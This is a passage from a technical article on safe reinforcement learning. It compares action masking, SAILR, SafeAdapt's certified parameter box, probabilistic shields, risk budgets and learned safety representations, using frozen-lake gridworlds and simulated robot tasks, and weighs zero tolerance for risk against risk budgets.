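The mathematics of masking explains why. Suppose that a network gives four actions the same score, so each has probability 0.25. Masking the third action replaces its score with a huge negative number, which leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the update pushes the four scores in the proportions

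0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33.

The gradient with respect to a masked action's score is zero, so training never directly lowers that score. If the mask is removed, the action can be as likely as it was before training.

Some systems can't keep their safeguard after training, for example because it depends on planning that is too slow for the finished product or on equipment that exists only in the laboratory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method for this case called SAILR. A backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is sufficiently riskier than the backup's own choice. The training algorithm receives the episode as if it had ended at that point with a reward of −1, so the agent learns that blocked actions are bad without suffering their consequences.

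After training, the agent runs alone. Wagener and colleagues bound its discounted probability of failure:

failure probability of the agent ≤ failure probability of the backup + ε.

Here ε is the amount by which the trained agent falls short of the best total reward in the modified problem. The bound improves on simply removing a mask, but it is useful only if training is very accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the total can be as high as 100. An agent that falls 1% short of that maximum has ε = 1, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To limit the extra risk to one percentage point, training must come within 0.01 of the best total.

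The method also loses some reward if good behaviour triggers the safeguard. If an excellent policy would trigger it in 1% of runs and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 2/(1 − γ) × 0.01 = 2 out of 100, plus ε. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods, and its final policies were safe to use without the safeguard.

### Certifying the policy itself

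A proof that the policy is safe would make the safeguard unnecessary at deployment, but any further training can invalidate the proof. Suppose an agent has learned to cross one lake safely and then has to learn another with holes in different places. Training on the new lake changes the network's parameters, and the agent may forget how to avoid the old holes. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a safeguard can hide this forgetting, because it keeps the agent safe while the policy gets worse.

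One approach is to limit how far the new policy may move from the old one. The method in *SPoRt* (2025) needs no labels or model of the environment. It first tests the old policy. If 1,000 runs contain no violation, the chance of a violation per run is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. During later training, it keeps the new policy's probability of any action to at most α times the old one. Over an episode of T steps, the risk then satisfies

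new risk ≤ old risk × α^T.

For T = 100 and α = 1.01, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.8%. For α = 1.05 it is about 39%, and for α = 1.1 it exceeds 100%. Over a long episode, the new policy must therefore stay very close to the old one, or the bound becomes useless. The bound has to account for the fact that any change in behaviour could make a violation more likely, because the method has no information about which actions are dangerous.

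SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, uses the labels to find a region of network parameters around the original ones where the most probable action in every safety-critical state of the old task is not labeled unsafe. It then keeps the network inside that region while the agent learns the new task. The method works in three phases.

1. A program lists every safety-critical state along with its safe actions. On the non-slippery lake, the list has eight tiles. Tile 6 has two safe actions and the others have three.
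2. The program finds a range for each parameter of the trained network, so that every combination of values within the ranges gives a safe policy. If the original parameters are θ, the new ones must lie between θ − α and θ + α, where α now holds a separate half-width for each parameter. Together the ranges form a box in many dimensions. Anisimov and colleagues call this a *Rashomon set*.
3. The agent trains on the new task as usual, but after each update the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. If a parameter started at 0.80 with a half-width of 0.05, and an update sets it to 0.91, the program changes it to 0.85.

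The policy network for the 4×4 lake has roughly 5,600 parameters, too many to test every combination of values, so SafeAdapt uses *interval bound propagation*. It starts with the range of each parameter, calculates the range of each value in the network's first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output scores. Suppose a state has one safe and one marked action, with calculated score ranges of 1.2 to 1.8 for the safe action and 0.3 to 0.9 for the marked one. In the worst case, the scores are 1.2 and 0.9 and the safe action has a probability of 57%, so it is the more likely action under every network in the box.

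The computed ranges contain all the true scores but can be wider than necessary, and they get looser with each layer. The resulting box is therefore safe but may be smaller than it could be, which leaves the agent less room to learn. To make the box as large as possible, the program maximises the sum of log αᵢ over all parameters, which is equivalent to maximising the box's volume.

### The probability test

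"The most probable action is safe" is a yes-or-no condition, and a search based on gradients can't use it directly. Anisimov and colleagues replace it with a smooth quantity, the total probability p that the policy gives to the safe actions in a state. If the state has m safe actions, the test is

p > m/(1 + m).

Passing it guarantees that the most probable action is safe, for the following reasons:

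1. The m safe actions have an average probability of p/m, so at least one of them has a probability of p/m or more. By the test, this is above 1/(1 + m).
2. The marked actions share the remaining probability, 1 − p, which is below 1/(1 + m). No single marked action can therefore reach 1/(1 + m).
3. Some safe action is thus more probable than every marked one.

The threshold rises with the number of safe actions, from 1/2 for one to 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. SafeAdapt takes the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state, M, and requires the total probability of the safe actions, p, to be greater than M/(1 + M) in every such state. On the non-slippery lake M is 3, so the threshold is 3/4. A policy that moves uniformly at random fails this requirement on tile 1, because it gives the three safe actions a total probability of exactly 3/4.

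Failing the test doesn't show that a policy is unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a state has one safe action with probability 0.25 and four marked actions with probability 0.1875 each. The total for the safe action is only half the threshold of 0.5, but the safe action is still the most probable one. Another example has two safe actions and a threshold of 2/3:

| Policy | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Marked action | Total on safe actions | Most probable action |
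|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | safe |
| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | marked |
| C | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | safe |

Going from A to B raises the total but makes the policy unsafe, because the safe actions divide their probability more evenly and the marked action becomes more probable than either. Below the threshold, raising the total can therefore make a safe policy unsafe. The arrow in the paper's Proposition 1(4) must mean "does not imply", because a plain implication would make every policy at or below the threshold unsafe, including A and C, which are safe.

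The most probable action in a state is guaranteed to be marked only when the safe actions' total probability is below 1/(1 + u), where u is the number of marked actions. The marked actions then have a total above u/(1 + u), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + u), which is higher than that of any safe action.

Rescaling the network's scores can often make a safe policy pass the test it failed. The network turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax function, and dividing the scores by a small number τ first makes the differences between the probabilities larger. The order of the actions doesn't change, so the agent still chooses the same action. In the five-action example, τ = 0.2 raises the safe action's probability from 0.25 to 0.51, just above the threshold.

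### What the guarantee assumes

Under the theorem's four assumptions, every network in the box chooses a safe action in every safety-critical state of the old task. Each update ends inside the box, so this holds throughout training on the new task.

The states and actions must be finite, because the program has to list every safety-critical state. With continuous positions and speeds, the program could list only a sample of the states, and the network might choose a marked action in a state between two listed ones.

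Every safety-critical state must have at least one safe action. On the slippery lake, tile 6 has none, so the total probability on its safe actions is 0 for every possible network. No box exists, so the method can't certify anything, even for the other ten tiles.

The original policy must pass the probability test, since the box is centred on it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because an agent that always takes the same route learns little about the tiles it avoids. Anisimov and colleagues therefore trained their original networks further on the list of safe actions. If a network still fails, the algorithm stops without producing a box.

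Finally, the agent must always take its most probable action. If it instead sampled actions from probabilities that barely pass the test on the non-slippery lake, it could choose a marked action almost a quarter of the time on each critical tile. The shortest route through tiles 4, 8, 9, 13 and 14 crosses four critical tiles, so up to 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68% of its attempts could end in a hole.

Agents normally draw actions at random while they learn, so SafeAdapt doesn't protect the agent during training on the new lake, where it may fall into holes as often as any other learner. SafeAdapt guarantees that the updated agent could return to the old lake at any point and take no marked actions there, provided it stops exploring. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal on either lake, because the box may not contain a policy that does.

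### What happened on the lake

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning, which trains on the new task without restrictions, and with *elastic weight consolidation*, which adds a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most on the old task. On the standard 4×4 lake, they report these averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Critical states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Reward, old lake | Success, new lake |
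|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The 0.88 for plain fine-tuning is 7/8 rounded, so the agent made an unsafe choice on one of the eight critical tiles. That choice put it in a hole in nine runs out of ten. An average over states can be high even when the one bad state lies on the agent's route.

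Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to important parameters, and it fails for the same reason as a penalty on marked actions. If changing an important parameter earns enough reward on the new task to outweigh the penalty, training changes it. SafeAdapt's limits apply regardless of how much reward the agent could gain by exceeding them.

The ice was almost certainly not slippery, though the paper doesn't state this. With the default slip, tile 6 of the standard map would have no safe action, and the method would have returned no box. The original policies also earned a reward of 1.00 in every run, while the best policy on the slippery map reaches the goal only 82% of the time.

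In a second environment, the agent had to collect safe apples on a 5×5 grid and avoid poisoned ones. The two rival methods, plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation, chose unsafe actions in about 7% of the critical states, but they never visited those states, so all their episodes were safe. SafeAdapt and plain fine-tuning both earned a reward of 0.96 on the new task, while elastic weight consolidation earned 0.86. The certificate's coverage of unvisited states made no difference here, but it would have mattered if the agents had started from a different square.

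Larger lakes with a diagonal layout were a harder test. On the 8×8 version, only 49% of the critical states had a safe choice after plain fine-tuning, compared with 79% for elastic weight consolidation and 100% for SafeAdapt. The box restriction may have reduced performance on the new lake, where SafeAdapt succeeded in 0.88 of runs and the other two methods succeeded in all of them. That difference probably comes from a single run. Ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 0.88, but that mean and the reported standard deviation of 0.33 are consistent with seven successes in eight. This is too little evidence to tell whether the box becomes a serious obstacle in larger environments.

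Small grids are useful for testing a certificate because a program can check every critical state and compare the outcome with the theorem. The theorem already guaranteed SafeAdapt's perfect safety scores, so they confirm that the implementation works. The rewards are more informative because the proof did not guarantee that the box would leave enough room to learn a second lake.

These experiments don't test how the method performs with wrong labels, because the researchers knew where every hole was and where every move led. If an engineer gave SafeAdapt the nine labels for non-slippery ice, it could certify the agent discussed earlier, which obeyed the two-line rule but fell into a hole about 96% of the time on slippery ice.

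## What does a conservative definition of safety cost?

An agent that refuses every risk may be unable to complete its task. On the slippery lake, an agent that obeys the propagated labels never reaches the goal, while the best policy reaches it with probability 14/17. In return, the agent stays safe and labelling is much easier, because the zero-tolerance labels of Anisimov and colleagues depend only on the transition graph. A designer who tolerates any risk above zero also needs the transition probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

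Tolerating some damage can greatly increase the number of pulls needed to reject a machine in the slot-machine problem of Castellano and colleagues. With zero tolerance, the player discards a machine after one damaging pull, which takes 10 pulls on average if the machine causes damage 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 10%, the player needs a statistical test with some slack, such as one that separates damage rates above 10% from rates of 5% or less. If the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine from the lower group, it takes roughly 150 pulls to reject a machine whose rate is just above 10%. The test is inconclusive for rates between 5% and 10%.

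### Small risks add up

The simplest way to tolerate some risk is to raise the threshold in the definition of U:

U_δ(s, a) = 1 if P(s′ ∈ S_u | s, a) > δ, and U_δ(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

Setting δ = 0 gives the original label, while δ = 0.01 allows any action with at most a 1% chance of causing harm at the next step.

An agent that takes a 1% risk of harm at each of 100 steps comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep the total below 5%, the per-step threshold δ would have to be about 0.05%, and longer episodes would need an even lower value. Only a threshold of zero keeps total risk under the same limit regardless of episode length.

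On the slippery lake, no threshold δ permits the sensible crossing while forbidding the direct route, which ends in a hole about 96% of the time. Every marked pair carries a risk of 1/3 or 2/3, so a δ below 1/3 removes no marks. The sensible crossing needs a δ of at least 1/3, because the player has to take a 1/3 risk whenever they slip onto tile 6. But raising δ to 1/3 removes all but two marks, which permits the direct route as well.

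### Judging actions by their long-run risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) compute, for each action, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Their shield blocks an action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a chosen factor. They argue that banning all risk limits exploration, and that in many environments no policy can avoid risk entirely.

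Multiplying the lowest available risk by a factor doesn't help when that risk is zero, because the product is also zero. In the top row of the slippery lake, moving up is perfectly safe, so the shield permits only that move, whatever the factor, and the player never sets out across the lake.

Adding a fixed allowance avoids this problem, but the permitted risks can add up over an episode. A shield could permit any action whose long-run risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above that of the safest one. On tile 0, the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal moves left, which has a long-run risk of 1/84, or 1.19%, so the shield permits it. On every other tile, that policy takes a safest action. The shield therefore permits the whole policy, which ends in a hole 3/17 of the time, or about 18%. The player often slips back to the top row and tries again, and the same allowance applies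 each time. On average the player moves left from tile 0 about 15 times per episode, and these 1.19% risks add up to the 18%.

This is a general weakness of shields that evaluate each decision separately. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that such shields do not guarantee an overall limit on risk. In one of their tests, a power-management task with a 1% risk limit, a shield with a fixed allowance blocked none of the actions a reward-seeking agent chose, and the agent failed 47.9% of the time.

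Zero tolerance also has a proven advantage. A shield should block every unsafe policy and leave every safe policy alone. With zero tolerance, a shield can do both, but for any tolerance between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can.

The proof uses a small example in which a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes harm every time. Whether the shield should allow the harmful action in the left room therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which never appears in the same run. With a limit of zero, the harmful action is forbidden in both rooms, so the shield can block it without information about the other room.

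Heck and colleagues respond with shields that meet the overall limit but may block some safe policies. Their method starts from a zero-tolerance shield and goes through recorded choices one by one. It permits a choice only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Checking this requires the full transition model. The table compares the two kinds of shield by the share of an agent's choices that they let through:

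| Task and agent | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed, zero tolerance | Choices allowed, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, reward-seeking | 12.5% | 2% | 97% |
| Small drone delivery, reward-seeking | 24.0% | 21% | 66% |
| Large drone delivery, reward-seeking | 91.2% | 16% | 74% |
| Power management, reward-seeking | 47.9% | 77% | 91% |
| Large drone delivery, cautious | 1.6% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

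Zero tolerance restricts some agents far more than others. The agent in the last row had learned to prefer safe choices, so a strict shield rarely overrode it. In the corridor, a strict shield overrode nearly every action the agent chose, although the agent would have met the 20% limit even without a shield.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

An agent can't use the same allowance repeatedly if it must track how much it has used. Castellano and colleagues use a running budget of this kind in their work on almost-sure constraints, where no episode may exceed a limit on total damage. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) applies the idea to a limit on the probability of harm.

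Their agent carries a number q along with its state, which is the risk it may still take from that point on. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole episode. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a new budget q(s′) for every state that might follow, under two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current one: Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q.
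- No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, because the agent couldn't keep to such a budget.

Suppose a player starts on tile 0 of the slippery lake with a budget of 5% and moves left. The player stays on tile 0 with probability 2/3 and slips down to tile 4 with probability 1/3. One permitted split gives tile 0 a budget of 0 and tile 4 a budget of 15%, because 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 15% = 5%. A player who is still on tile 0 after the move then has no budget left and must stay in the top row from then on. This prevents the repeated attempts that made the fixed allowance fail.

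Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that respects the budgets stays within the overall limit during and after training. They also prove that the restriction does not reduce the reward a safe policy can earn, apart from a small loss if the lowest achievable risks are approximate.

For the lake, it is possible to work out exactly what each bit of tolerance buys. Without a step limit, no policy that starts in the top row achieves more than 14/3 successes for every fall. The highest possible chance of reaching the goal with a total risk of at most p is therefore

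14p/3, for p up to 3/17.

| Permitted risk of falling | Best chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 23.3% |
| 10% | 46.7% |
| 3/17 (17.6%) or more | 82.4% |

The player can reach these figures by deciding at random, before the first move, whether to attempt the crossing. With a limit of 5%, they attempt it in about 28% of episodes. This meets the limit on average across all episodes, but each attempt still carries the full 18% risk.

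All of this requires the transition probabilities. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) try to do without them. Their method, ProSh, learns a critic that estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after each action. Its budget limits expected total cost instead of the probability of harm.

The ProSh shield works on probabilities of actions, not on single actions. In a simplified version of the paper's main example, a risky action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, a safe action earns and costs nothing, and the budget is 0.5. If the agent wants to take the risky action with probability 0.8, its expected cost is 0.8, which is too high. The shield then mixes in the safe action with probability

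λ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0) = 0.375,

so the risky action keeps a probability of 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The agent earns 0.5 on average and exactly uses up its budget. A zero-tolerance shield would block the risky action, and the agent would earn nothing.

The guarantee is only as good as the critic. If the critic's largest error is Δ and costs have a discount factor γ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to about

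2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a critic error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. The budgets in the experiments were 5 and 10, so the critic would have to be far more accurate for the theorem to give a useful bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best safe policy remains available to the agent, but only for deterministic environments.

ProSh did better in experiments than the bound would suggest. It controlled simulated robots in six tasks, with three training runs per task. Its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training in the two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period in two tasks that involved driving in a circle. In the two harder tasks, which had scattered hazards, ProSh was much safer than four of the five methods it was compared with, but it earned less reward than some of them, and its costs sometimes exceeded the budget. The fifth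 method, PPO-Saute, stayed safe in these two tasks but earned almost no reward. Three runs are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Even when ProSh stayed within the budget, its robots still violated the safety conditions, though infrequently enough to keep the average cost within the limit.

### Estimating the probabilities during training

Many designers know the graph but not the probabilities, and don't have a simulator that can sample every action. Brorholt and colleagues studied this situation with an agent that starts with the graph and an empty table of counts. The agent learns its task by trial and error and records each transition. After every 1,000 episodes, a program turns the counts into probability intervals and computes a new shield from them.

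The shield permits an action if the agent could then keep its risk of harm over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. By default, it calculates this risk using the worst probabilities that fit the intervals. If no action qualifies, it permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The shield does not count risks that the agent has already taken.

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated every run 100 times, which is far more than most studies in this field manage. The default configuration gave these results for the trained agent:

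| Environment | Hazard | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | a predator that the agent may slip towards | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | holes scattered among several goals | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | slips along the more rewarding of two roads | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | a gravity well that drags the agent in | 8.27 | 3.9% |

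In most of the five environments, an agent whose shield lacked the true probabilities caused about as many accidents during training as one whose shield used them. In the gravity environment, however, lacking them reduced the reward by more than half.

In the aircraft environment, the share of unsafe episodes exceeds the shield's nominal limit of 5%. The shield seldom found an action that met the limit, so it mostly used its fallback rule. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle's.

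### The price of looking further ahead

The number of steps that the shield looks ahead made a large difference in two of the environments:

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
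| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may lead the agent into an unsafe state. A shield with a 75-step horizon still let the agent take the risky road, which suggests that most of the danger lies near the end. A shield with a 100-step horizon covered the whole road and blocked it. The agent then had no more accidents but lost nearly half its reward. A designer with zero tolerance for risk could have reached the same decision from the graph alone, without estimating anything.

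The gravity environment has no such clear cutoff. Each extension of the horizon made the agent safer but reduced its reward, and with a horizon of 200 steps it earned about 5% of what it had earned with a horizon of 6.

Part of this effect comes from keeping the tolerance at 5% while the horizon grew, not from foresight. If the risk is spread evenly, a 5% tolerance allows about 0.85% per step over 6 steps, but only 0.026% per step over 200. Lengthening the horizon without raising the tolerance therefore also tightens the per-step limit, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of foresight and a tighter limit.

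A longer horizon didn't always reduce the reward. In the sinkholes environment, extending it from 6 steps to 200 raised the reward from 48.50 to 57.18 and left the share of unsafe episodes almost unchanged. In the antlion environment, the reward fell from 6.42 to 5.33, but the agent was no safer, with 3.1% of episodes unsafe at both settings.

### When caution blocks its own evidence

A conservative shield is supposed to allow more actions as data come in. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so, but it needs many samples of each state-action pair. A shield that also controls which data the agent collects may never become less restrictive.

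An agent would have to try a harmless action 59 times without an accident before a 95% upper bound on its risk fell below 5%. Until then, a shield that tolerates 5% risk and relies on the upper bound will block the action if a safer option is available. The agent therefore never makes the 59 tries, and the shield keeps blocking the action. Brorholt and colleagues observe that their shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data.

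To remedy this, they let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick at random from all available actions, including blocked ones. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had one acceptable route. This did little harm where the first route happened to be good, but in the antlion and gravity environments it kept the agent from finding better ones. The drawback of ignoring the shield is that the agent has no protection on those steps during training.

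Frequent updates can make the problem worse because early shields are based on little data. In the gravity environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes led to a final reward of −2.32 and no accidents, while updating it every 2,000 episodes led to a reward of 12.92 and accidents in 8.2% of episodes. In the antlion environment, the shorter interval led to both a lower reward (−10.74 compared with 6.06) and more accidents (9.7% of episodes compared with 4.0%). But in the sinkholes environment, the agents with more frequent updates earned the most reward. Brorholt and colleagues found no interval that was best in every environment.

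Cautious estimates can even make an agent less safe. Suppose a familiar route has a true accident risk of 8%, and the agent has had 80 accidents there in 1,000 tries. The upper end of a 95% interval is then about 10%. Another route has a true risk of 2%, but the agent has tried it only ten times, without an accident, so the upper end of its interval is about 31%. A shield that uses these upper ends keeps the agent on the familiar route, which is four times as dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues give this explanation for their results in the aircraft environment, where cautious estimates did not produce the safest policies. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield then forced it to stay there. An optimistic shield, which uses the most favorable probabilities that fit the data, let the agent look for a better route.

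Zero-tolerance labels avoid this trap if the graph is known. They don't depend on the counts, so more data would never remove a mark, and the agent loses nothing by not collecting it. If the agent also has to learn the graph, the trap remains, as it did for the robot that had to treat every untried action as unsafe.

### Learning to be too careful

An agent can become overcautious even without a shield. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents to cross a small island without stepping into the water. Entering the water ended the episode and brought a penalty. The agents entered it often early in training, and the penalties made them underestimate the value of every state, including those far from the shore. They ended up moving back and forth between two or three tiles near the start. They avoided the water but didn't reach the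 goal consistently.

Mani and colleagues then gave the agent its distance to the nearest water as an additional input. With it, the agent learned to rate only the tiles beside the water as bad, explored more of the island, and found the best route. The penalty was the same in both cases, so the excess caution came from the missing distance information.

In most tasks nobody can supply such a distance, so their method learns one. After each episode, it labels every visited state with the number of steps that remained before harm occurred. A neural network learns to predict this number as a set of probabilities, and the agent receives the prediction as part of its observation. The table shows the effect on CPO, a standard algorithm that limits expected cost:

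| Task | Performance, CPO alone | Performance, with predictions | Harm in training, CPO alone | Harm in training, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% success | cost 2,715 | cost 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | cost rate 1.61 | cost rate 1.49 |

The agents improved on both reward and safety, so the original ones had been giving up reward without becoming safer. The results varied a lot between the five training runs, especially in driving. Mani and colleagues also found that making safety a higher priority still reduced both accidents and performance, with or without the predictions.

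The benefit doesn't carry over to every setting. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tested the same method on two collections of real driving data. On one, it raised the success rate of four of the five algorithms. The fifth, CPO, became more conservative on both, with lower costs but also less reward and fewer successes. The method also has a limited horizon. Mani and colleagues note that it would rate the start of a long one-way track as safe even if the track led to certain harm, which is close to what happened at the crossroads.

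### When is zero tolerance worth it?

The best reason to tolerate no risk is that some harm can't be undone. A limit on average risk makes sense if the gains from many good episodes can make up for a bad one, but it makes little sense if the bad one destroys the only robot or kills somebody. Risk also accumulates over the episodes of a long deployment, just as it does over the steps of an episode. An agent that keeps its risk of an accident within 5% in each of 100 independent episodes may still have a 99.4% chance of at least one accident.

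With zero tolerance, the designer also doesn't have to estimate the probabilities of rare events, which often matter most and have the least data. The labels are also easier to audit, because anyone can challenge a 0 by naming one way the action could lead to harm. To challenge a claim that the risk is 0.8% and not 1.2%, they would need thousands of trials. With a risk budget, they would also need to know what the agent did earlier in the episode.

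The first argument for tolerating some risk is that zero tolerance makes some tasks impossible. The lake is an extreme example, but the corridor in the tests by Heck and colleagues is not much better. Jansen and colleagues add that taking small risks early can reduce the total risk, because an agent that explores more may learn a safer way to behave. The aircraft results fit this argument, although the alternative there was an overcautious estimate rather than a ban on all risk.

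Zero tolerance also gives the agent no guidance when every action carries some risk. On tile 6 of the slippery lake, for example, the labels don't show which action is the least dangerous. Decisions about hospital patients and aircraft in flight are often like this, since doing nothing is also an action and may be the worst one.

How much a conservative definition sacrifices depends largely on whether the agent can stop safely. A warehouse robot that can halt at any moment loses some time when it refuses a doubtful move, so zero tolerance for risk sacrifices little. If the robot can't halt safely, a risk budget is more sensible, provided somebody can estimate the probabilities well enough to enforce it.

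A designer can also set different tolerances for different harms. For the warehouse robot, they could forbid any action that might lead to a collision with a person, but assign scraped shelves a cost and a budget. The ban requires only the graph, so the designer needs the estimates only for the shelves, where a mistake does little damage.
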